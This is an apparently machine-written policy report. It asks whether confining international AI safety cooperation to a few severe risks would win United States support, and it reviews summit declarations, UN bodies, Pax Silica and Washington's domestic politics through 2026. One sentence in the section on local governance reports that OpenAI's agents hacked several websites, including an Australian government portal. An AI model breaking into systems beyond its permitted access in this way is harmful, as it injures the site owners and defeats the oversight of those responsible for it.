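# Winning United States support for international AI safety cooperation, and whether a narrower agenda helps

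## What would it mean for the United States to join, and why does it matter?

International cooperation on AI safety is governments' attempt to deal jointly with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These dangers include its use in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of highly autonomous systems. Most of this cooperation concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It became a regular part of diplomacy in 2023, when the British government invited other governments and the leading AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. Since then governments have produced declarations, scientific reports, a network of testing bodies and a new United Nations forum, but no worldwide treaty that limits frontier AI.

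Most of the companies that build frontier AI are American, and the US government has accepted some international arrangements on AI safety and refused others. One proposal for winning its support is to narrow the agenda to a few severe risks, dropping subjects such as development, culture and labour. Judging that proposal requires knowing what would count as joining and what exactly would be narrowed.

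### Where governments meet

Five channels matter most:

- The AI summit series started at Bletchley Park and moved on to Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, with each host shaping much of the agenda.
- The United Nations (UN) opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026, and a scientific panel of 40 experts supplies it with evidence.
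- The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, discussed AI at its June 2026 summit in Évian, where company executives joined the leaders for a working lunch.
- The network of AI safety institutes links government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.
- Direct talks between the United States and China bring together the two governments whose companies develop almost all the leading models.

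The United States and China are also building their own international coalitions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

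### Degrees of joining

The least demanding way to take part is to attend. A government that sends a delegation hears the others and states its own view without committing to anything. The delegate's rank gives some idea of how much the government cares. Tanner and colleagues describe the United States as taking part in Geneva at the working level, through a senior adviser from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A government can also lend an expert, as 29 nations did for the advisory panel of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries at Bletchley commissioned the series to which that report belongs.

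Endorsing a declaration goes a step further, because the government puts its name to a statement of shared views, for instance that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement doesn't require immediate action, but legislators, journalists and other governments can quote it back to the government later, so diplomats bargain hard over the wording.

A technical network requires continuing work by specialists. AI safety institutes can compare methods, run the same tests on the same model and share results. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Those agreements would make it a valuable partner regardless of what American diplomats say about declarations.

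A political commitment is a promise between governments that does not bind them in law. *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, a US submission to the UN's International Law Commission, describes such commitments as a routine tool of American diplomacy and gives flexibility as a main benefit. The Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation of US government rules, cites the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as an example of a text with "political or moral weight" that is not an international agreement. That weight can be considerable, as when dissidents in the Soviet bloc spent years citing the Act's human rights passages against their own governments.

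The last degree of joining is to accept binding duties. Under the same American regulation, the parties must intend their agreement to be legally binding and governed by international law. A state that breaks such an agreement violates international law. American law provides several ways to enter a binding agreement, some of which involve the Senate.

These degrees are in rough order of commitment, but a government can skip some of them. For example, its technicians could cooperate every week even if it hasn't signed a declaration. A more formal promise also doesn't always change more. A binding treaty to hold an annual meeting requires less of a government than a political commitment to halt a training run.

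### Three things that "narrow" can mean

People who call for a narrow agreement may want fewer subjects, fewer members or lighter duties. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal treat membership and the scope of issues as separate choices that states make when they set up an institution. Here, "agenda breadth" means scope in their sense, the number of subjects an arrangement covers. A 1965 deal between the United States and Canada had a narrow scope, covering trade in cars and little else, while the Antarctic Treaty System has a broader one that includes scientific, economic and political questions.

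The weight of a treaty's duties needs a separate measure. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states behave differently from how they would without it. For a tariff treaty, depth is the gap between the tariff it allows and the tariff that would otherwise exist. Nobody can observe the second tariff, so they suggest using the situation at signing, or the trend before it, as a stand-in.

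They care about depth because a good record of compliance can mislead. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have picked easier pieces. Governments choose treaties in much the same way. If American developers already publish safety policies, the United States will fully keep a promise that they will publish them, but even a formal promise of this kind has almost no depth.

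The breadth of an agreement's agenda, the size of its membership and the depth of its duties can vary independently, as three invented examples show. Suppose all 193 UN members signed a treaty that covered only the training of the very largest models, and let foreign inspectors into their data centres to check compliance. That agreement would have a narrow agenda but universal membership and heavy duties. Now suppose Britain, Japan and the United States adopted joint licensing of AI developers, common liability rules, shared controls on chip exports and a single privacy law. That agreement would have a broad agenda and heavy duties but only three members. Finally, suppose every government endorsed a text on safety, development, human rights and trade in which each promised only to carry on as before. That agreement would have a very broad agenda and universal membership but would impose no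 new duties.

This matters because an American refusal can have different causes, and a shorter agenda addresses only one of them. If Washington objects to a chapter on development, deleting the chapter may help. If it objects to foreign limits on American companies, a text confined to frontier safety would still contain the part it dislikes. And if it objects to a forum where 192 other states have a say, covering fewer subjects would not address the objection.

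Proposals tend to change several of these things together. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) set out three possible scopes for the summits: the safety of advanced AI alone, as at Bletchley; advanced AI together with its opportunities, as at Seoul; or advanced AI plus other topics, as in Paris, where the French hosts added the future of work, innovation and culture. Their recommendation includes a core track on the governance of advanced AI, mainly for countries with significant capabilities and for the big companies. That track would have both a narrower agenda and a narrower membership, so if the United States joined, it would be hard to tell which of the two had persuaded it.

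### Why American participation matters

Building frontier AI takes enormous computing power ("compute"), which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world.

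These are shares of a sample. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same American and Chinese shares for March 2025. Their data cover an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they believe the distribution is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, cautions that Chinese figures of this kind are lower bounds because information about China's computing infrastructure is patchy.

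*Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar answer by a different method. It draws on customs records and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese figure is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. But even if China's share were double the estimate, the United States would be far ahead.

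Ownership of AI compute is about as lopsided as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. American law can often apply to American owners even when their hardware is abroad.

The United States has a smaller lead in models than in compute. By the United Nations panel's count, institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 (55%), those in China 35 (33%) and those everywhere else 13. China's share of models is about twice its share of compute. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a country's share of the hardware is only a rough guide to its share of the systems that worry people. An agreement without China would also leave a large share of notable models uncovered.

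The United States also has power over the supply of chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the US government restricts their export. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Washington shares this power with others, since the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The export controls also have gaps. Epoch AI notes that current US rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power outside China, with some restrictions on who they are and what they do with it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American hardware gives Chinese models a platform to spread. It is also unclear how Washington will use its controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive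 Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between dealing with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects something in between.

The US government has legal authority over most of the developers and most of the machines that an agreement on frontier AI would need to cover. If the United States stays out, a company in California can keep training models that the signatories have agreed not to train. Koremenos and colleagues note more generally that states outside an agreement may evade or undermine its rules. China would presumably be slow to accept limits that did not apply to its main rival.

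US participation also matters because of the information its government can get. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, as the United Nations panel observes. CAISI's agreements give the US government early access to models from several leading companies, and most other governments have nothing comparable.

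Other governments can still act on AI without the United States. The computing figures concern who can restrain the building of frontier systems, but many harms arise where people use AI. Any government can decide how its own police, schools and hospitals use it. Governments that regulate large markets can also set terms for foreign sellers. Under European Union (EU) law, companies that put high-risk AI systems on the European market will have to report serious incidents, wherever they have their headquarters, although the EU has put off its high-risk rules by 16 months. Domestic institutions may also influence AI's economic effects. The UN panel contrasts a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect. Data from two countries are thin evidence, but they fit the panel's view that the same technology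 can have different effects under different institutions.

### The dilemma

Governments without frontier AI companies have their own reasons to take part. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer states with computing power, skills, data and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' preference makes sense because most of them depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is a well-known precedent for offering states something in return for joining. It widened its subject matter to win members by offering peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

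In its strongest form, the dilemma is that an agenda narrow enough to keep the United States gives many other governments a reason to stay away. Rules on frontier AI that leave out the United States miss most of their purpose. The United States will accept an agenda of a few severe risks but will walk away from one that adds development, access and fairness. Many other governments come for exactly those subjects, and a meeting about dangers they did not create, in systems they do not own, offers them little.

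Each step of this reasoning is a claim about how governments behave, and could be wrong. The claim about Washington is the least certain. The American speaker in Geneva stressed adoption and economic growth, and in June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on the opportunities of AI, which suggests that Washington does not want to talk only about safety. The dilemma is therefore a hypothesis, to be tested against what the United States has signed and refused, and what other governments did when the agenda changed.

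## Which international AI texts has the United States accepted and refused?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the United States decided at least eleven times whether to endorse an international text on AI or join an international AI body. It accepted seven and refused four. None of these eleven texts and bodies creates legal obligations, but the Biden administration also signed one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, in September 2024.

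| Date | Text and forum | Subjects | China | United States | Reason the US gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, AI summit | Severe risks of frontier AI, with passages on rights and development | Signed | Signed | Many of the risks cross borders |
| Mar 2024 | Resolution 78/265, UN General Assembly | Safe AI, development, digital divides, human rights | Co-sponsored | Proposed | Safe AI should benefit all countries |
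| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, AI summit | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Did not sign | Signed | The three goals depend on each other |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement, AI summit | Access, safety, competition, work, environment, governance | Signed | Refused | None for the text itself; a speech against heavy regulation |
| Dec 2025 | Pax Silica declaration, US-led meeting | Supply chains for AI | Outside | Led and signed | Economic security |
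| Feb 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI | Backed | Declined to back | None reported |
| Feb 2026 | Principles on military AI, A Coruña summit | Responsible military use of AI | Refused | Refused | None reported |
| Feb 2026 | Vote on the members of the UN scientific panel | Evidence on AI in general | For | Against | Overreach by the UN |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration, AI summit | Access, growth, security, science, skills, efficiency | Signed | Signed | None; the official US account of the summit omits it |
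| Jun 2026 | Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, US-led meeting | Light regulation, supply chains, investment | Outside | Led and signed | Shared prosperity |
| Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration, US-led meeting | Protection of AI technology and infrastructure | Outside | Led and signed | No country can secure these supply chains alone |

### The Biden administration accepted narrow and broad texts

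The Bletchley declaration was broader than the summit's reputation for narrowness suggests. The 28 countries that signed it, together with the EU, focused mainly on frontier AI and acknowledged that it could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also welcomed work on inclusive growth, sustainable development and human rights, and supported help for developing countries. The United States had therefore already signed a safety text containing the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" before they appeared in the title of the Paris statement.

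The General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which American diplomats proposed, was broader. Its title mentions both safe, secure and trustworthy AI and sustainable development, and its provisions cover topics ranging from digital divides to human rights. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. A few months later, the United States supported a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which the Assembly also adopted by consensus.

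In Seoul that May, the United States joined nine other countries and the EU in a leaders' declaration that safety, innovation and inclusion are interrelated goals. It also signed the statement from the ministers' meeting the next day. China took no part in the leaders' session, and its officials attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

The Biden administration accepted every text in this part of the table, so its record can't be used to tell which features of a text mattered to it. The record does show that no permanent American interest rules out a broad agenda. The administration was willing to discuss development and rights in the same document as safety, and it wrote such a document itself when it wanted the votes of developing countries.

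### The refusal in Paris

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The United States and Britain did not sign the closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports 60 signatories on the day of signing, including China, India, Japan, Canada and Australia.

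JD Vance, who had been the American vice-president for 22 days, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, and complained about what European digital laws cost American companies. He argued that AI systems should be free of ideological bias and that American AI should remain the world's gold standard. He also warned governments that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would make them dependent on those states.

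The speech is best known for the phrase "hand-wringing about safety", but Vance also said that safety concerns would not all disappear. His complaint was about priorities, and he thought such conferences made governments too cautious. He didn't discuss the statement's wording, and the US government published no list of objections to it, so any explanation of the refusal is an inference from the speech and from US actions elsewhere.

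Britain's refusal helps test that inference. The British government said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security, which is close to the opposite of Vance's complaint about the regulatory direction. Both governments had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and both turned down this broad statement on the same day. A shorter text confined to severe risks might well have won back the British, but it is much less clear that it would have won back Vance, who had just told the audience that safety was the wrong thing to focus on.

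### Two narrow subjects that Washington dropped

A year later, the Trump administration refused three things within about two weeks. Two of these refusals are more informative than the Paris refusal because the United States had earlier accepted nearly the same thing in each case.

The International AI Safety Report collects scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The United States backed the first full edition, published in January 2025, but declined to back the second, published in February 2026, which China and the EU both backed. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, said that US officials had commented on earlier drafts. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the new edition as concrete about testing and mitigation and clear about gaps in the evidence. The edition covers few subjects and asks governments for no promises, so an administration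 that objected only to broad agendas should have had little difficulty with it.

The second case is a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI, which a group of governments has held since 2023. The United States endorsed the results of the first summit, in The Hague, and the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles. The United States and China did not sign, although the principles were non-binding and covered only military AI.

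In both cases the subject stayed the same, but the United States changed its answer after a change of administration. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the record, although the wording of the texts and relations with Europe also changed. It counts against the idea that a short agenda is enough to bring the United States in.

The third refusal concerned the UN's scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and most American allies voted in favour. The US delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence.

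The panel has since shown some restraint. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations in their first report because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But the panel's agenda is wide, with findings in seven domains that include human rights, culture and the economy. In explaining the American vote, the delegate objected to who was doing the work rather than to the breadth of the agenda, so a UN panel confined to biological weapons would have met the same objection.

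### Paris and New Delhi side by side

The New Delhi summit closed the same month with a declaration that the United States did sign. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) reports that the United States joined more than 80 countries, while Brookings, writing in March, counts 91 countries and international organisations. The two figures are compatible because Brookings includes bodies such as the EU. The roughly 90 endorsers included every member of the G7, as well as China, Russia and Iran.

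The Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration were both broad and non-binding. The Paris wording on safety quoted in the comparison below comes from a draft that *The Guardian* saw before the summit ended.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | AI Impact |
| Access | Wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides | "Democratizing AI resources"; access for social empowerment |
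| Economy | Innovation without concentrated markets | Economic growth and social good; "wide-scale adoption" |
| Safety | "ethical, safe, secure, trustworthy and human rights-based AI" | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |
| Work | The future of work and labour markets | Human capital development |
| Environment | AI that is sustainable for the planet | Efficient AI systems |
| International arrangements | Closer coordination of international governance | "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks |

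The Paris and New Delhi lists of subjects are nearly identical. Paris had six priorities and New Delhi had seven "pillars", so New Delhi's list was slightly broader by a simple count, and it added AI for science. If breadth had been the problem in Paris, the United States should have refused in New Delhi as well.

The accepted and refused texts differ more in vocabulary than in subject. Tech.co notes that the Paris draft also referred to gender equality and linguistic diversity. The administration that received it had spent its first weeks ending federal diversity programmes and leaving the Paris climate agreement, so even the words "Inclusive and Sustainable" in the title would have made it hard for an American official to sign. In New Delhi, the governments covered many of the same subjects in terms of growth and adoption. According to MeriTalk, they named their security pillar "secure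 and trusted AI", and the joint statement that the United States organised in Washington four months later used the same two adjectives.

This explanation has limits. The United States signed despite a pillar on "democratizing" AI resources, which is about fairness between rich and poor countries. The administration also sometimes uses the word "safe" itself. Brookings points to guidance from April 2025 in which the White House budget office told federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" and to protect civil rights. So objectionable words may have been enough to make the United States refuse a text it already had little interest in, but it seems doubtful that they would have made it refuse one it wanted.

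The two texts differ more clearly on governance. The Paris signatories wanted more coordination of international governance, while the New Delhi signatories described their frameworks as voluntary and non-binding. Brookings suggests this may help explain the American decision. It says the endorsement "might reveal some openness" to voluntary cooperation, even though Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. The wording makes no legal difference, but "non-binding" can matter a good deal politically, because officials can point to it when critics at home ask what the government has conceded. However, Bengio's report proposed no governance at all, and the United States still withheld its support.

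The hosts also differed. France is a leading member of the EU, whose digital laws Vance attacked in his summit speech. India had just announced a trade deal with Donald Trump and joined Pax Silica during its summit, so an American refusal would have embarrassed a partner that the United States was courting. But India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, and the United States rejected the Paris statement two days before Trump received Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, at the White House. French hosting did not prevent later agreement either. When France hosted the G7 in June 2026, the leaders adopted nine declarations, and Tanner and colleagues report that these included commitments on designing AI systems safely for children.

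The White House's account of the delegation's work in New Delhi, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), doesn't mention the declaration. It is mostly about the American AI Exports Program, through which the government helps foreign buyers acquire American chips, cloud services and models. The delegation announced that partner countries' AI companies could be included in the export packages. It also announced a new fund at the World Bank, further lending programmes, and a branch of the Peace Corps to help with deployment. Kratsios warned that developing countries were falling behind in adopting AI and urged them to use it in health care, education and farming.

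A declaration in favour of spreading AI around the world is good advertising for a government with a programme to sell AI abroad. The United States did not yet have such a programme in February 2025, but Vance made a sales pitch in Paris anyway, so the commercial motive was already there. Over the following year, Washington gained something specific to offer and a reason to want the goodwill of governments that might buy it.

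Timing, rather than content, may explain some of the difference. French officials had negotiated much of the Paris statement while Joe Biden was still president. The Senate did not confirm Kratsios until March 2025, and the new administration had no AI strategy until July. For a government three weeks old, refusing a long text partly shaped by its predecessor was the safest response. By the New Delhi summit, it had a policy and a team, and had had a year to tell the Indian hosts what it could accept.

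Trade and the governance wording fit the two decisions best, and the Paris vocabulary and the early date may also have contributed. The decisions alone can't show which of these mattered, because all four were reasons to refuse in Paris and sign in New Delhi, but the negotiating drafts could. If American diplomats asked India to insert "voluntary" and "non-binding", the governance wording was a condition of signing. If India offered those words unprompted and the Americans barely read the text, the United States signed mainly to please a customer and ally.

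### The texts that Washington led

The other three texts the United States has accepted since January 2025 are all part of Pax Silica, an American project. Seven countries launched it in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, counted 25 signatories by August.

The founding text is *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), which Australia's Department of Industry published. It ranges from minerals, energy and logistics to data centres and frontier models. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", deal with dumping and overcapacity, and protect sensitive technologies from outside influence or control. They call trustworthy systems essential to their mutual security and prosperity, but they do not mention catastrophic accidents, testing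 or loss of control.

The joint statement of June 2026 is a separate document with a looser membership. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The text itself, in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is milder. The governments "support" policies that advance innovation, "aim to champion" a pro-growth environment for regulation, "plan to deepen" cooperation on supply chains and "endeavor to facilitate" cross-border venture capital. The statement has almost no depth, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense of the term, because a signatory could pass a strict AI law and defend it as pro-innovation.

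The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 goes a little further. By then the administration had begun to use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general, and the declaration concerns the supply chains behind it. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology means goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft could give a hostile actor military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The governments also proposed five working groups, one of them on SI security and resilience.

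Ten states signed that day, according to the State Department: the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Higher counts include governments that planned to sign. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), on the Chinese news site iFeng, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to follow within days. Ten days after the signing, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine others.

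The declaration contains no shared list of controlled technologies and no binding common export controls, as iFeng observes. Spending may be a better test of how serious the project is. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), the State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and later invited bids for a cargo-verification system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama. The outlet could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

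Much of this concerns China without naming it. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco signing by calling AI the common property of humanity and objecting to closed, exclusive circles. Some EU members, which Washington is trying to recruit, have a different worry. According to iFeng, drawing on the *Financial Times*, they are concerned that the American rules are too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy.

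These three texts protect AI infrastructure from rivals, thieves and shortages, so they are not cooperation on AI safety in the sense used at Bletchley. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said at the June summit that the administration views danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security" (The National, 2026). That approach has some overlap with the safety agenda, since a stolen frontier model is dangerous under either view. But an accident or a loss of control inside an American company has no obvious place in it.

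### Does breadth predict the answer?

The number of subjects a text covered did not reliably predict whether the Trump administration would accept it. If the administration had accepted narrow texts and refused broad ones, its decisions on three of the five proposals from outside Washington would have been different: the Safety Report, A Coruña and New Delhi. Only Paris and the UN panel fit that pattern. The American-led texts don't fit it either, because the founding Pax Silica declaration and the June statement each cover many subjects.

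China's position is no better at predicting whether the United States will accept a text. Both countries signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, and both refused in A Coruña. The United States signed without China in Seoul and refused in Paris, where China accepted.

A cruder rule, that the Trump administration signs what it organised itself and refuses everything else, correctly predicts seven of the eight decisions, missing only New Delhi. The three acceptances it predicts are weak evidence for the rule, because governments seldom organise a signing ceremony and then decline to sign. Of the other five texts, the administration accepted only one, and one case is not enough to show which features of that text led it to sign.

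The change of president in January 2025 makes it hard to tell from the longer record whether broader agendas reduce American support. The United States accepted every text in the table from before that change. Summit agendas also widened over the same period, from Bletchley to Paris, so support would appear to fall as agendas broadened even if breadth had no effect. The comparisons that hold the subject constant, on military AI and on the Safety Report, suggest that the new administration accounts for most of the decline.

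No text in the table directly tests the narrow agenda. A direct test would be a short, voluntary declaration on a few severe risks of frontier AI, drafted by a friendly government and put to the Trump administration. The Safety Report came closest in subject and the New Delhi declaration in form, and the United States accepted one and refused the other.

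## What in Washington decides whether the United States joins?

The agreements Washington has signed show what it accepted, but seldom why. The Trump administration has explained its general view of international AI governance in several speeches and strategy documents, and that view has hardly changed since 2025. Its domestic policy has changed more, because companies, security agencies, Congress and voters have all pushed for changes, and not always the same ones.

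### The administration's case against global governance

The fullest version comes from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who led the American delegation in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He prefers rules for particular sectors and uses, which governments can make by updating existing laws. A company that sells diagnostic software can then expect future rules to resemble the current ones. An international regime would add a second set of rules, written by officials whom the country's voters cannot remove.

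Kratsios also worries about the harm caution can do. His example is nuclear power, which in his view could have been a foundation for abundance but went unused for decades. He thinks that focusing on speculative risks entrenches incumbents and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. The concern about tyranny is serious because an agency that could halt any large training run in the world would have enormous power, and so would any government that captured it.

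The second part of the case concerns China. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the administration says it wants to turn the American lead into "an enduring global alliance" and to stop adversaries from free-riding on American innovation. The leading country has the most to lose from a limit that its rival evades. Courts, journalists and outspoken employees also scrutinize American companies, so a broken promise would probably be discovered sooner in the United States than in China.

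The administration distrusts the UN in particular. In New Delhi, Kratsios complained that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance has an atmosphere of fear. In September 2025, he told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In another statement at the UN, the United States called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" but offered to work with other countries on innovation. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* describes a US preference for working with like-minded nations.

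*National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the administration still wants the United States to take an active part in international bodies, because otherwise China might fill the gap. It wants this even though it accuses those bodies of promoting "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values. Sending a mid-level adviser to Geneva fits that reasoning.

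The last factor is the wish to sell American AI abroad. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and spending on that scale requires foreign customers. The think tank CSIS reports in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that the aim of the July 2025 order on AI exports is worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models.

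That aim is in some tension with the argument for local rules. Kratsios promised his audience that the United States would not impose global standards. But a country that runs its hospitals on American models will in practice take many of its safety rules from American companies, even though buying a product is not the same as signing a treaty.

The case for local governance is weakest on harms that cross borders. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Australia can regulate how Australians use AI, but it can't inspect a test environment in California. Local governance protects Australians from such an incident only if American governance works, and nothing in the New Delhi speech addresses this.

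The doctrine also makes it harder to win over Washington by narrowing the agenda. Cutting climate and equity would remove subjects Kratsios dislikes, but CSIS reports that at the Security Council he also called existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, an "ideological fixation". Advocates of a narrow safety agenda often want to cut the social subjects and keep existential risk. An agenda focused on biological weapons and other security threats would have a better chance of winning support. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists biosecurity, model evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities.

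### Security officials have gained ground

In May 2026 Trump called off the signing ceremony for an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity at the last minute, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) links the decision to reported objections from prominent technology executives, while Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) attributes it to concerns about regulation. Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

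Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies first develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects secret networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Trump included a clause stating that this section of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

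The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, or 30 days could be too short to find problems. The report also describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. It compares the order's treatment of AI with controls on sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses.

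They report that the administration, which rules out licensing, nonetheless required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration seems to object less to using state power over AI than to standing rules that would limit its own choices, especially rules written by foreigners.

The order matters for diplomacy because it gives only a consulting role to the Commerce Department's standards institute, which contains CAISI, the body that foreign AI safety institutes know and work with. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the review system. In October, Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

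Intelligence officials are more used to sharing secrets with a few close allies than to publishing them. In August the leading companies agreed to the government's framework for reviewing models, but the administration kept the text private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still secret in September. The arrangement may make quiet cooperation with Britain or Australia easier, but most governments can't adopt thresholds they aren't allowed to read.

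### The companies can stop things, and disagree about what they want

The May postponement is the clearest sign of company influence, although the accounts of the executives' role are second-hand. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* also reported in 2025 that technology companies were launching a $100 million pro-AI super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit on campaigns as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. A senator who favours an international agreement has to consider that such a fund could spend against them in the next race.

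Personal access also matters. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had an outsized influence on the White House's approach to China and AI. Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China, and in 2025 the White House let the company sell its H20 chip there in return for 15% of the revenue. The Center for AI Safety notes that opponents, including six Democratic senators, objected to the arrangement on national security grounds.

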